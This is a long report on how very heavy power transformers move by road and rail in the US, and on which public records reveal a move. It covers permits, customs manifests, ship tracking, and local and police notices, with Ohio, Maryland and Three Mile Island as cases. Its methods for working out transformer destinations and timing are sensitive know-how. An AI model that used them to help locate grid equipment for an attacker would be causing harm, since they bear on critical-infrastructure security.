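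A bridge that fails at first may pass under restrictions, because the ordinary calculation assumes that the vehicle bounces and that another truck may be alongside. Suppose a girder has 6 units of strength to spare and the load uses 7.5, including a 30 percent allowance for bouncing. The rating factor is 6 / 7.5, or 0.8. If the vehicle crosses at walking pace, engineers can drop the allowance, which reduces the load to about 5.8 units and raises the rating factor to 1.04. Closing the bridge to other traffic also helps because, according to TxDOT's *Oversize Permits*, engineers can then usually assume that only one load is on the bridge.

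The state may also tell the driver to keep to the center of the bridge and not to stop on it. Some trailers can widen to spread the load over more girders, and some loads cross diagonally for the same reason. In an extreme case, the hauler can build a temporary bridge over the existing one.

Bourland and colleagues wanted to know whether Texas was allowing dangerous loads to cross bridges without a bridge analysis because its weight threshold for requiring one was high. The average threshold across 46 states was about 165,000 pounds, and Texas had the highest at 254,300. They drove two loaded dump trucks, weighing 96,400 pounds together, across a Brazos River bridge with three continuous steel spans totaling 720 feet. Sensors on the girders recorded how far the girders' ends tilted, while satellite positioning tracked the trucks.

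The researchers calibrated a computer model of the bridge with these measurements and used it to test other vehicles. They concluded that the Texas threshold was sound for long steel-girder bridges like this one, but Texas has more than 51,000 bridges of many types. They also estimated that loads at the upper stress level would significantly shorten a bridge's life even if they made up only 5 percent of the total. None of the states that answered the survey had completed a study of this kind of wear.

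Calculations can also be too cautious. Ohio's software indicated that a 442-ton (401-tonne) vehicle might overload a bridge on its route. Researchers tested the bridge with dump trucks, predicted how it would respond to the vehicle, and measured its response during the crossing. The greatest stress was 10,000 pounds per square inch, not counting stress from the bridge's own weight. That is about a third of what structural steel of that era can take before it deforms. An inspection afterward found some cracks across the concrete deck.

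Engineers need the load drawings to write the bridge report, which must identify the bridges on the route. Anyone with the report could work out most of the route from those bridges alone.

### Wires, escorts and travel hours

If the load is too tall to pass under the wires along the route, crews have to raise or remove them. In Illinois, a hauler whose load is 17 feet high or more must contact every company with overhead lines on the route. The permit application must include each company's name, the person the hauler spoke to and a telephone number. The companies then send crews to meet the load, so the hauler has to predict its progress closely enough that the crews don't arrive late or have to wait.

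Private escort drivers warn other traffic, and police close roads and control intersections where needed. Illinois requires state police if the load is more than 18 feet wide, 18 feet high or 200 feet long, or if a bridge must be clear of other traffic. The hauler must arrange the police escort at least 24 hours ahead. Indiana requires police for superloads of 200,000 pounds or more if the vehicle has to slow down for bridges on the route. Some states use a different crew for each police district, so the load may have to wait at the boundary for the next crew.

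Permitted travel hours are short. Illinois allows the widest and tallest loads to move only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays, unless the state makes an exception. A transformer moving at 10 miles an hour, as the one in Arizona did, could cover at most 60 miles a day under that limit. Indiana's superload escorts run from 8:30 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., also on weekdays. Ohio had its transformers moved on Sundays, so the permitted days depend on how each state prefers to avoid traffic.

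The hauler usually applies for city and county permits after the states have approved the main route. These permits matter most at the end of the trip because a rural substation is often on a county road. Illinois will not knowingly route a load off a state highway onto a local road that the load might damage unless the hauler can prove that the local road official has agreed.

The heaviest loads, sometimes called megaloads, go through roughly the same steps as other superloads, but nearly every step takes more analysis. They are also more likely to leave the state highways, which adds local permits and utility work. Illinois may ask for a special written agreement, extra insurance and a layer of crushed stone to protect the pavement. It can also restrict the move to days when the forecast chance of rain is 30 percent or less.

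### How long does a permit take?

Illinois issues most routine permits automatically as soon as its system has processed the application and payment. Routine permits are quick to get because in most states they need no route survey, bridge analysis or review by the highway districts.

Superload permits take longer. Alaska DOT's *Superload Notice* requires five business days' notice, and NCDOT asks for at least ten. TxDMV's *Superheavy Single-Trip Permits* lists six to eight weeks, unless the state already has an approved route on file, though another version of the page lists three to four weeks. These times cover only the state's review. Moving the Ohio transformers took 14 months to plan, and most of that work had to be done before a complete application was possible.

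The permit does not last long. Illinois gives the hauler five working days to make a single trip, and Kentucky gives ten days. Indiana's permits are also valid for ten days if the load needs a police escort. A superload permit is therefore a late sign of a project, coming well after the utility has ordered the transformer and often after site work has begun.

According to Pavement Interactive, a road engineering website, the date and time of a superheavy move are hard for even highway officials to know in advance, and it suggests that they call the hauler. North Carolina partly solves this by requiring the hauler to call before using a superload permit to confirm the effective date, origin and destination.

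Permit fees are small compared with the cost of the move. At NCDOT's rates, a permit for the 825,000-pound Ohio transporter would cost about $2,200, nearly all of it for weight. A proposed amendment to the Kentucky Administrative Regulations would charge $120 for a single trip and another $500 for a superload's bridge analysis.

### What the permit gives and what it omits

Kentucky Administrative Regulations' *Special overweight or overdimensional motor vehicle load permits* requires a hauler to give a "general description of the cargo," the effective date and the specific roads on form TC 95-10, the state's single-trip application. The hauler must also provide the truck's make, identification number, license plate, registered weight and axle arrangement, and the name, address and telephone number of its operator or owner.

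The regulation does not require the cargo owner's name or a delivery address. The cargo description could be "transformer," but "electrical equipment" also seems to satisfy the rule. The only company sure to be named is the one that operates or owns the truck.

Kentucky's list and the Illinois rules together give a good picture of a finished permit. It normally includes:

- the name of the hauler
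- the truck's license number
- the width, height, length and gross weight of the loaded vehicle
- the weight on the axles and the distances between them
- the origin and destination, at least as points on the state's road network
- the state roads that the load must follow
- the dates on which the permit starts and ends
- a short description of the load
- conditions on speed, travel hours, escorts and bridge crossings

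Nothing in these rules requires it to include:

- the owner of the transformer, or the customer that the substation will serve
- the transformer's capacity and voltages
- its shipping weight without the trailer and trucks
- the purpose of the site, or whether the transformer is new or a replacement
- the county and city roads at the end of the trip
- the hour at which the load will pass any particular place

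Illinois permits evidently can also include a make, model, description and serial number, because the state treats an error in any of them as a violation. The rule does not make clear whether these details belong to the truck or the cargo. A transformer's serial number would allow its manufacturer to identify the exact unit and the buyer.

The application file can also reveal more than the permit. The haulage contract that Texas required in 2011 would have named the hauler's customer, which might be the utility, the manufacturer or a freight agent. TxDMV has since asked for a signed certificate about the transport agreement, which may reveal less.

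The missing local roads matter because they are closest to the site. A state permit might end where the load turns off a highway, several miles from the substation, and only the county's permit would show the rest of the route. Outsiders can use the permits to locate a site only if they can obtain them, and how precisely they can locate it depends partly on whether the county issues written permits.

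A project with several transformers is easier to recognize. Illinois waives a new district investigation for identical loads that move within 21 days, and TxDMV charges only $35 for each additional identical permit ordered within 30 days. Haulers so have a reason to apply in batches, and several permits with the same dimensions, route and destination would show roughly how many transformers a site was receiving. Transformers in a slower project would be harder to count this way. The seven in Wyoming took more than four months to move, so under rules like these their permits would have been spread over several batches.

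## Which records of a move can the public see?

Moving a transformer creates far more records than an outsider can easily get. The state has the permit application, the railroad has the clearance file, and customs officers have the ship's cargo list. Some are free online, some require a formal request, and some stay private. The times and costs below are typical.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | When it appears | Cost |
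|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic notice | State transport department, local news outlets | Date, size and weight, often the roads, sometimes the cargo and destination | Usually two to five days before the move | Free |
| Permit file | State permit office | Hauler, dimensions, axle weights, route, dates | Days to months after a request | Nothing to a few hundred dollars |
| Published permit dataset | A few governments, such as New York City | One entry for each permit | At each update | Free |
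| Council and police notices | Cities, counties, police departments | Local roads and closures, sometimes the project | Days or weeks before the move | Free |
| Import manifest | US customs, companies that resell the data | Sender, recipient, cargo, weight, port | Days after the ship arrives | Usually a subscription |
| Ship tracking | Tracking companies, a federal archive | The ship's movements, but not its cargo | Within minutes; archives later | Free or by subscription |
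| Rail freight statistics | The federal rail regulator | Broad types of goods and large areas | A year or more later | Free |
| Rail enthusiasts' sightings | Forums and photo sites | The rail car, place and date | Hours to years later | Free |
| Hauler's publicity | The hauler, trade magazines | Equipment and weights, often the owner and site | Weeks to years later | Mostly free |

### Traffic notices

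State transport departments issue traffic notices to warn drivers about delays, and local news outlets repeat them. J News Network's *Super load* (2026) reports that Ohio's department gave two days' notice of a transformer move in November 2026. The notice included the load's weight (523,000 pounds), the area where the trip began and the trip's length (127 miles). WYSO's *ODOT* (2024) reports that the same department gave two days' notice of a transformer move in 2024. The department described that load as 306 feet long, 16 feet 6 inches wide and 16 feet 2 inches tall, which are clearly the dimensions of the whole vehicle.

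States disclose different details about a move. In August 2026, Maryland announced a 560,500-pound (254-tonne) transformer two days before it was due. Clark (2026), in *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*, reports that officials named two counties but gave no route or arrival time. The New Hampshire Department of Transportation's *Nighttime Supermove from Nashua to Keene* (2024) names the hauler and the highways and gives a combined weight of 455,000 pounds for the load and its hauling equipment, but describes the cargo only as "heavy equipment." At that weight, it could be a transformer, a turbine or a factory press.

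Sometimes a notice gives the destination. Pennsylvania's transport department named the Homer City Generating Site, a power plant property, as the end point of a superload in September 2026, according to WDAD's *DETAILS ANNOUNCED ON THIRD “SUPERLOAD”* (2026). The Michigan Department of Transportation's *Superload transport in eastern U.P. set for July 22* (2025) named the cargo (a dump truck component) and its destination port five days before the move.

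Ohio has released the most information, for nearly two dozen oversize loads that traveled in 2024 from a dock on the Ohio River to the center of the state. The largest carried equipment for Intel's chip factory. For these, the Ohio Department of Transportation's *Last of four extra-large super loads to move to central Ohio* gave a map, a day-by-day route and free e-mail alerts. Idaho did something similar around 2011 for loads belonging to Imperial Oil, an ExxonMobil affiliate, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The Idaho Transportation Department put the highways, dimensions and travel hours online because the public and the press kept asking about them.

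State travel notices are a poor way to count transformers. States have little reason to issue a notice for a load that barely slows traffic, so smaller transformers can move without one. Transportation departments also remove old notices from their websites, and a local newspaper's copy may be the only one left.

### Can anyone request the permit?

Every state has a public-records law, and a permit is a government record. Access therefore depends mostly on the exceptions in each state's law and on how the permit office applies them.

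The answer is clearest in Tennessee. The Tennessee Secretary of State's *Overdimensional & Overweight Permits* (2023) is a records schedule, which sets how long an agency must keep each type of document. It covers permits, route surveys, letters and even recordings of haulers' phone calls to the permit office. The state marks all these records as not confidential and free of sensitive information. It keeps them for six years after the end of the calendar year, so a permit from 2024 should survive until the end of 2030. But only Tennessee citizens have a right of access under the state's records law, so a researcher elsewhere may need a resident to make the request.

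Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Public Records Request Requirements and Fees*, the state's transport department discloses every record it holds unless a state law exempts that record. This general policy has no special rule for permits. The requester has to use the department's form, and the department can charge for handling the request.

*Requesting public records*, in the Washington Administrative Code, lets people apply online or in writing if they describe the records well enough for staff to find them. For loads over 200,000 pounds, WSDOT, the state's transport department, requires a written application at least 30 days before the move, with evidence of the move's purpose and whether it is necessary. The file might therefore show that a transformer was for a new substation, which the route and weight alone would not reveal. Kentucky's form does not require this explanation.

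Pennsylvania's application is closer to Kentucky's. According to OpenEI, it includes a general description of the load, the starting point, the destination and the proposed dates. PennDOT, the state's transport department, must respond to a records request within five business days, but that response may only be a notice that it needs up to 30 more days. Pennsylvania agencies generally cannot charge for the time staff spend searching, so a short permit file should cost little. State law lets an agency withhold a record if releasing it would be reasonably likely to endanger the physical security of a public utility or other infrastructure. PennDOT could try to use that exception for a transformer, but its argument would be weaker in a case like Homer City, where it gave public notice of the load.

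Oklahoma is more restrictive, at least in its written requirements. The permit office asks for the company's name and the permit number on its form, the Oklahoma Department of Transportation's *RECORDS REQUEST and CONSENT TO RELEASE*. An outsider is unlikely to know the number. The requester must also be the party named in the record, have that party's signed consent, or give a reason for being entitled to the record without it. The form lists government work, legal proceedings and insurance as reasons, with a blank line for "other."

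These reasons closely resemble the exceptions in the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which protects personal information in driver and vehicle records. The Oklahoma form also uses the term "driver record(s)." A superload permit mostly describes a company, a truck and a load, so a journalist might successfully challenge a refusal based on drivers' privacy. The only price on the form is $3.25 per copy of an annual permit for electric utility vehicles.

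It is unclear whether the public can see hauling permits in Virginia. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them and tells requesters that public records are open unless a specific exemption applies. One exemption covers vehicle information, which Code of Virginia's *Records of Department; when open for inspection; release of privileged information* defines to include descriptive vehicle data and "vehicle activity data," without mentioning hauling permits. If a permit counts as vehicle information, an ordinary resident could not get it under this section. However, the same law requires the DMV to give vehicle information, with the personal details removed, to any business organization that asks in writing, which might include a newspaper company.

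Tennessee treats permits as open records, Oregon releases them by default, and Washington and Pennsylvania accept requests for them under general records laws. Oklahoma's form restricts access, and Virginia's law is unclear on whether the public can see them. These rules don't guarantee that a particular file will be released. An agency can black out parts of it, and the requester can appeal.

### How to find one permit among thousands

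An open permit file is useful only if someone can find it among the many others a state issues. GAO's *TRANSPORTATION SAFETY* (2015) lists 231,133 overweight permits in Indiana in 2013 and 9,451 in Alaska. TxDMV's *Oversize/Overweight Permits Issued by Quarter* (2025) lists about 150,000 to 195,000 permits a quarter in Texas in recent years, or roughly 700,000 a year. These totals are free to view, but they don't show what any truck carried.

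Limiting a request to single-trip permits above 400,000 pounds would exclude nearly all the construction machinery and steel in these totals, but it would also miss the smallest large power transformers. This works best if the permit office can sort its database by weight. If staff have to open each file by hand, the request costs more and the agency may ask for a narrower one.

The cargo description is a less reliable filter, because it can be so vague that a search for "transformer" would miss some of them.

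### Published datasets and studies of permit records

New York City publishes its permits in bulk. NYC Open Data's *Over Dimensional Vehicle Permits (ODVP)* (2018), available as a spreadsheet file, has one row for each permit in the city's system for daily oversize permits, and a companion dataset lists the permit conditions. The city last updated the data in March 2026. The dataset covers trips that need the city's permission, so a transformer bound for a substation upstate would appear only if it crossed the city. Most states publish less, such as totals, permit rules and maps of restricted roads.

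Highway researchers with access to the underlying permit records have used them to make detailed maps. The largest of these projects, the Texas Department of Transportation's *Accommodating Oversize & Overweight Loads*, used 3.1 million Texas permits from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The permits listed each load's origin, destination, dimensions, weight, axle layout and description. Staff had typed in much of this information by hand, and preparing it for mapping software took what the team called a "huge programming effort". The team then mapped many of the routes and recommended a statewide network for the most common types of load.

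*Methodology to Map Routes from Truck Permit Database* describes a way to map routes from archived West Virginia permits. A permit usually gives the route as a list of road names and turns, which mapping software cannot draw directly. The method matches those roads to the state's linear reference system, which identifies each point by its road and its distance along that road. Network analysis then connects the pieces into a continuous path. In *Research Pays Off*, Titi, Coley and colleagues (2019) describe software that uses Wisconsin's permit database to show which routes oversize trucks have taken.

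All three projects were meant to help highway departments plan roads and manage permits, not to find transformers or new substations. But they show that the permit files contain the routes, so the main obstacles are access to the files and messy data. Someone who got the same records could select the heaviest loads and see where their routes on state roads ended, though the last few miles on county roads would be missing in many cases.

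### Council and police notices

For those last miles, the best records often come from local governments. A county or city may require the utility or hauler to sign a road-use agreement, which makes the signer responsible for repairing any road damage. If the agreement needs a vote, it appears on a public meeting agenda, often with the draft attached. The agreement can name the developer and the construction site, since the local government wants to know who will pay for repairs. In Illinois, public bodies must post their agendas at least 48 hours before a meeting, and many do so earlier.

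An agreement usually covers all the heavy traffic for a project, including gravel trucks and cranes, so it can appear months before a transformer arrives and may not mention one. Police notices come much later and are more specific. For example, a department may announce on social media that a street will close on a certain morning, and residents often add photographs and guesses about the load.

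Public records cover these moves very unevenly. A small county may have no oversize permit system, and its road supervisor may agree to a move by telephone. If no one writes that agreement down, a records request cannot produce it.

### Import records and ship tracking

An imported transformer leaves a record before it reaches an American road. The ship's operator gives US Customs and Border Protection a manifest, or list of cargo, and federal law makes much of the manifest public. Data companies buy the manifests and sell searchable versions, often for $100 a month or more. A typical entry gives the sender, recipient, ship and port, the cargo's weight, and a short description of the cargo.

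The weight in public customs data is especially useful for a single object as heavy as a transformer. It is close to the shipping weight and excludes the trailer and trucks, which traffic notices include in their figures. The recipient is less useful because it may be a freight agent or the manufacturer's American branch. The delivery address may be no more precise than the port. An importer can also ask customs to keep its name and the sender's out of the public data.

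The manifests cover only arrivals by sea. They would include the Korean transformer that reached Ohio in 2013 but not the four that came by rail from Canada. Monthly trade statistics from the US Census Bureau cover every mode of transport. They are free and appear about five weeks after the month ends. They give the number and value of transformers by country and customs district. This might reveal a single delivery in a district that rarely receives any, but it would not identify the buyer.

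Ship-tracking services use the identity and position signals that large ships must broadcast to avoid collisions. Anyone can view recent positions on free websites, while older tracks usually cost money. The federal government also publishes a free archive for US waters. The signals don't describe the cargo, so a researcher first has to find the ship in a manifest and can then use its track to confirm when it called at the port. Moves are harder to follow on the rivers because only the towboat, not the barge, broadcasts its position.

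### Why rail moves leave fewer public records

Most American freight railroads are private companies that own their tracks and bridges. They check heavy loads themselves, so the rail leg has no state permit. The railroads and the shipper keep the clearance file, and public-records laws do not normally cover it.

Federal law also bars railroads from revealing a shipment's contents, destination or route to outsiders without consent if the information could be used to harm the shipper or recipient. And a train rarely disrupts traffic enough to prompt a public notice. It may block a crossing for a few minutes, while a transformer moving by road can close a highway for hours.

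The Surface Transportation Board, the federal rail regulator, collects a yearly sample of waybills, the documents that give a rail shipment's goods, weight, origin, destination and route. The public version is free, but it replaces stations with large economic areas, each of which can cover dozens of counties. It also groups goods into broad categories and omits some locations where few stations handle a given type of goods. A rare load like a transformer may not be in the sample. The full version is confidential, and the board grants access mainly to government agencies and to researchers and others with an approved need.

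The board also publishes weekly figures on train speeds and carloads, along with the railroads' financial reports. These help shippers judge a railroad's service, but they don't identify individual loads.

Rail enthusiasts photograph unusual trains and post the place, date and rail car's number, often on the same day. Schnabel cars attract particular attention because there are so few of them. A photograph can show that a certain car was on a certain line, and sometimes the manufacturer's name on the transformer's tank, but it seldom shows where the train is going. Scenic or busy lines also have more observers than others, so a lack of sightings is weak evidence that no transformer passed.

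Most rail trips end with a road leg, which creates the usual permits and notices. A transformer that travels by rail all the way into a power plant or substation can avoid them.

### What haulers publish themselves

Haulers provide some of the best descriptions of completed moves. They send photographs and technical details to trade magazines, post videos and enter their largest jobs for industry awards. Berg's articles on the Ohio moves, for example, give the transformer's manufacturer and owner, its weight without the transporter, the transporter's own weight, and the location of the rail siding. A state permit need not include most of these details.

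Haulers prefer to publicize difficult jobs, since routine deliveries are poor advertising. The customer may also forbid publicity in the contract, which seems especially likely if the project is confidential. Articles tend to appear weeks or months after the move, too late to give early notice of construction, though they can still help identify a site.

### The security case for secrecy

The U.S. Department of Energy wrote in 2024 that transport routes are "kept private as a national security measure." Large power transformers take years to replace, and losing several could cause long blackouts. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and the attack drew national attention to the equipment's weak protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015) lists the confidentiality of information about critical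 transformers among the issues for Congress.

But the department's statement is too broad for road transport. Ohio announces transformer moves in advance, and other states have done so too, because drivers and ambulance crews need to know when a road will be blocked. The load is also impossible to hide once it is on the road, and it often has a police escort. The department may have meant rail routes, which the railroads do keep private, or the practice of utilities and manufacturers.

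As a compromise, Maryland withheld the route and New Hampshire described the cargo only vaguely, but both still warned drivers. Withholding the route protects the load better, while a vague cargo description mostly makes it harder to learn what a site is receiving.

The argument for secrecy is strongest before and during the move. Afterward the transformer stands in a fenced yard visible from the road and in aerial photographs, so an old route reveals little that an attacker could use. A state could reasonably delay releasing a permit until the move is over.

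### Does federal secrecy law cover a state road permit?

The main federal protection for sensitive grid records covers critical electric infrastructure information (CEII). Records that qualify are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. State and local governments also cannot release them under their own records laws, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). This would override even Tennessee's open policy if a superload permit qualified as CEII.

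The first condition is that a federal agency must have generated or received the information. An ordinary permit doesn't meet this condition, because the hauler applies to a state office and the state issues the permit. Tennessee may be an exception. According to its records schedule, the state shares this series with the US Department of Transportation, so some of its permits may have reached a federal agency.

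Information counts as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, or the Secretary of Energy designates it as such. Sending a document to the federal government does not automatically designate it. A state that refuses to release a permit on this ground should be able to identify the designation.

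FERC also limits CEII to specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack and that gives more than the location of the infrastructure. A permit gives a vehicle's weight, dimensions and route. It identifies the destination only as a location and does not show how the substation works, which lines depend on it or what would happen if it failed. Before a move, someone might argue that the route and timing could help an attacker, but most of the permit would still be about the truck and its roads.

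Finally, the equipment must be important enough to fall under the Department of Energy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The rule covers systems and assets of the bulk-power system, roughly the high-voltage grid, whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It excludes local distribution facilities. Only some large power transformers would meet this test, and a permit rarely contains enough information to identify them.

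An ordinary state permit therefore almost certainly falls outside the federal protection, but an attachment might not. If a utility gave the Department of Energy a plan showing a substation's design and weak points, and the department designated it as CEII, a state with a copy in its permit file would have to withhold it. The rule would not obviously cover the hauler's own drawings or the list of roads.

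A state that wants to keep a transformer permit secret would have a better chance under its own law. Pennsylvania has a security exception, and many other states have similar ones. These exceptions usually require some likelihood of harm, which is easier to show for a transformer still waiting at a port than for one that has been in service for a year.

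## How much did recent moves give away?

Between 2024 and 2026, officials in Ohio, Maryland and Pennsylvania announced very heavy loads, some of them transformers. Their announcements usually showed how big a load was and roughly where it was going, but the owner and purpose of the site were harder to learn. When the purpose was public, it was mostly because a company had announced the project long before the load moved.

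### The transformer on US 68 in Ohio

In November 2026, the Ohio Department of Transportation announced plans to move a transformer from a dock near Manchester, on the Ohio River, to a site on US 68 near the line between Clinton and Brown counties. According to J News Network, the department said the load was 230 feet long, 12 feet 10 inches wide and 18 feet 6 inches tall, and listed the highways on its 127-mile route. The department did not name the owner or the project in the announcement.

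For most of the trip, the route gave little indication of the destination. The county line is about 40 miles northwest of the dock in a straight line, but the planned route ran east to Portsmouth and north to Piketon before turning west. The first part followed the roads that superloads for Intel's chip factory had used in 2024. Crews had already moved or adjusted large overhead signs, traffic signals and utility lines for those loads, according to the Ohio Department of Transportation. That may be why the hauler accepted such a long detour. Someone who saw the transformer in Portsmouth could reasonably have guessed that it was going to Columbus or Intel.

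### Does 523,000 pounds include the trailer?

The department gave the weight as 523,000 pounds, or 262 tons (237 tonnes). This is almost certainly the gross weight, because the department gave it together with a length that is clearly that of the whole vehicle. In the earlier Ohio and Wyoming moves, the transformer made up between 45 and 57 percent of the gross weight. At those ratios, a transformer that weighed 523,000 pounds alone would have put the gross weight at 918,000 pounds or more. That would match the heaviest Intel loads, but this vehicle was seven feet narrower, and the department's press secretary expected its move to be less disruptive than the largest of those.

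News reports don't reliably distinguish a transformer's weight from that of the loaded vehicle carrying it. WHIO, a television station in Dayton, described a transformer bound for a Duke Energy site in Warren County as 629,436 pounds and 201 feet long. No transformer is that long, so the length must be the vehicle's, and the weight probably is too.

Two moves from a rail site in Fairborn to the same AES substation allow a closer comparison. WHIO reported that the loaded vehicle weighed 416,276 pounds in one move and that the transformer weighed 369,400 pounds in the other. If both descriptions are right, the second transformer was far heavier than the first. More likely, both figures are gross weights and the second vehicle was a little lighter.

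Each estimated transformer weight in the table is 45 to 57 percent of the announced figure, assuming that figure is gross. The percentages are rough, and a transformer on a short, light trailer could weigh more than the top of that range.

| Move | Announced weight, pounds | Vehicle length, feet | Estimated transformer weight, tons (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren County, Ohio, October 2024 | 752,216 | 306 | 169–214 (154–194) |
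| Warren County, Ohio, for Duke Energy | 629,436 | 201 | 142–179 (128–163) |
| Baltimore and Harford counties, Maryland, August 2026 | 560,500 | Not given | 126–160 (114–145) |
| US 68, Ohio, November 2026 | 523,000 | 230 | 118–149 (107–135) |
| Fairborn, Ohio, first example | 416,276 | 117 | 94–119 (85–108) |
| Fairborn, Ohio, second example | 369,400 | Not given | 83–105 (75–96) |

### What is under construction near the county line?

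The best candidate for the US 68 transformer's destination is Invenergy's solar farm in Clinton County, described on the project page *Yellow Wood Solar Energy Center* as a 300-megawatt plant. Invenergy expected electrical construction to begin in the second quarter of 2026 and testing about a year later. A main transformer delivered in November 2026 would fit that schedule.

The weight is also consistent with a generator step-up transformer for the solar farm. InfraSure, a company that compiles public data on power plants, lists the farm's grid voltage as 345 kV. In the Department of Energy's table, a 300 MVA generator step-up transformer for a 345 kV line weighs 185 tons installed. If it were a quarter lighter for transport, as the furnace transformer was, it would travel at about 139 tons, within the estimated range. But a 300 MVA transmission transformer from the same table would travel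 at about 128 tons, so the weight does not show that the unit was for a power plant.

Grid filings also mention a new substation. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states, studies each proposed power plant before it can connect. In a study of a different project, PJM assumed that AE2-221, a project in its connection queue, would already be in service with its Lynchburg Substation. Lynchburg would replace the Clinton Substation as the far end of one of the lines studied. InfraSure's *Yellow Wood Solar Energy Center (PJM-AE2-221)* identifies AE2-221 as the solar farm and gives its connection point as the 345 kV line between Clinton and Stuart.

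The solar farm may therefore involve two sites. The Lynchburg Substation would connect the plant to the transmission line. If the power arrives there at 345 kV, the substation needs circuit breakers but no large transformer. The transformer would instead be at the solar farm's own substation, to raise the voltage of the power from the panels.

The location is the weak point in linking the transformer to the solar farm, whose reference point in federal data is about seven miles east of US 68. A plant of this size covers several square miles, so its substation could be some distance from that point, but seven miles is a long way. The state may have given the place where the load would leave the state highways, or a yard where it would wait. The transformer may also have been for another project.

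Another project in the county is a less likely match. AES Ohio's *Clinton Substation Expansion 1 Project* describes work near Wilmington, well north of the county line, to accommodate another 345 kV line and two customer feeds. The utility expects the work to support new demand for power, which would interest anyone looking for large customers. But the equipment list has nine breakers and a compensator, which helps hold the voltage steady, and no transformer.

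The public trail ends at US 68. A solar farm was under construction in the right county at the right time and probably needed a transformer of about this size, but no document connects it to the load. Two kinds of record could settle whether the load went there. The solar farm's application to the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that approves large energy projects, should include a map of its substation. A county permit or road-use agreement could show where the load went after the highway. A recent aerial photograph might be quicker to check than either.

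### When officials named the substation or the owner

Other Ohio announcements were more specific. In October 2024, the Ohio Department of Transportation's *Super load to create major traffic impacts in Warren County area* listed a power substation on Butterworth Road as the destination of the 752,216-pound load. The department did not name the substation's owner, but a street name is enough to find a substation on a map, which usually makes the owner easy to identify.

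Duke Energy was publicly known as the owner of its transformer from the start. The Warren County Engineer's Office also announced that Union Road would close for about five hours, and it announced a new date after the moving company delayed the trip. In neighboring Greene County, the public learned the hauler, the starting point and the exact substation for both Fairborn moves. For one of those moves, the information came from the county engineer and the city of Fairborn.

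Even so, these details don't show why the utility needed the transformer. Two deliveries to the same AES substation could mean the utility was expanding the site, replacing old equipment or buying a spare. Only the utility's plans or filings would show which.

### What Ohio disclosed about the Intel loads

Ohio was far more open in 2024 about the nearly two dozen superloads for Intel's factory in New Albany, near Columbus. The four largest were cold boxes, which chill air until it separates into nitrogen, oxygen and other gases. Portsmouth Daily Times' *Last of the XL loads to traverse Scioto County Aug. 9* lists the last one as 23 feet tall, 20 feet wide, 280 feet long and 916,000 pounds (415 tonnes). The load was due to leave the Manchester dock on August 7 and reach the factory site six days later, with overnight stops in named towns.

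The state had treated the June load the same way. FreightWaves' *Transport of ‘super loads’ across Ohio prompts congestion warning* reports that officials announced the 458-ton load five days before it set off and gave its stops and delivery date.

The department also announced much smaller pieces. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Two more “super loads” moving from Adams County to New Albany* (2024) covers two absorbers identical to a pair moved the weekend before. Each weighed 129,000 pounds (65 tons, or 59 tonnes), less than a large power transformer without its trailer. The state evidently treated the factory as one project and announced even its modest loads, so a notice is little indication of how heavy or important a load is.

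An outsider could use these notices to follow part of the factory's construction. The cold boxes showed that its gas-supply plant was arriving, and the load numbers showed how far the deliveries had progressed. The site was already public, because Intel had announced the factory in 2022.

The two sets of notices also show that someone who knew only the weights, the dock and the first few towns could not have told which loads were electrical. The cold boxes and the US 68 transformer left from the same dock and used the same first stretch of road. The cold boxes were heavier than the US 68 transformer, but so was the vehicle that carried the Warren County transformer, at 752,216 pounds.

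### Was Maryland's transformer going to Three Mile Island?

Maryland disclosed less about its 560,500-pound transformer. Clark reported that it was due to travel through Baltimore and Harford counties on the night of August 31, 2026.

The state gave more detail about another oversize load, part of a large metal sculpture, scheduled for the day before the transformer. Clark (2026), in *Maryland traffic faces oversized double whammy*, names the two roads the sculpture would take into Washington and gives its travel hours, 3 to 7 a.m. on Sunday. For the transformer, the article gives only the counties and the night. This looks like a deliberate choice to protect the transformer, though the state may not have settled its route yet. Clark's articles are secondhand accounts, so the original notice may have contained more.

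The timing and weight suggest this may have been a transformer for Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that Constellation Energy is restarting. Constellation had ordered three transformers from South Korea. Combs (2026), in *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash*, gives the first one's weight as 262 tonnes (about 578,000 pounds), within 3 percent of Maryland's figure.

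But the dates rule out the first transformer. *A single transformer weighing 250 tons crossed an ocean and a bay* (Albero Rojas, 2026) reports that the transformer reached the plant on August 17, two weeks before the Maryland move. The article appeared on September 8, so readers could easily mistake it for news of a September delivery. Combs's article of August 21 also reports that the transformer had arrived that week.

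The first transformer passed through Maryland, but apparently not on its highways. Albero Rojas, drawing on the Pennsylvania Capital-Star, reports that it came by ship to Baltimore and continued by barge and train, travelling by road only for a short final stretch. The Maryland load could still have been one of the other two transformers if Constellation changed its transport plan. No public evidence supports that, and the first delivery suggests that Constellation preferred to avoid roads.

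The weights also match less closely than they seem to. If Maryland's figure is gross, its transformer weighed about 126 to 160 tons, little more than half as much as the one at Three Mile Island. The weight of the Three Mile Island transformer is also uncertain. Albero Rojas gives 250 tons, or 500,000 pounds, which is well below Combs's 262 metric tonnes. The two figures would nearly agree if Combs's were in American tons.

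A transformer delivered in Maryland may be for an existing site. Constellation (2026) reported installing a 151-ton (137-tonne) transformer from Alabama during a refueling outage at Calvert Cliffs, the state's only nuclear plant. That delivery was months before the August load and at the other end of the state, but a transformer of that weight on a suitable trailer could easily have a gross weight of about 560,000 pounds.

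An outsider could learn which two counties a transformer crossed and on which night. Both counties border Pennsylvania, and the load may have continued into that state. Its owner, origin and destination remain unknown.

### What did the Three Mile Island delivery reveal?

Two days after the transformer arrived at Three Mile Island, Constellation itself released a video of the move and called the delivery a "huge milestone" in its plan to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027.

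The order had been public for nearly two years. Ellichipuram (2024) reported it that October in *Constellation orders transformer to revive Three Mile Island nuclear plant* and put its value at $100 million. Albero Rojas gives a price of roughly $35 million for all three units. The larger figure may also cover other equipment or installation.

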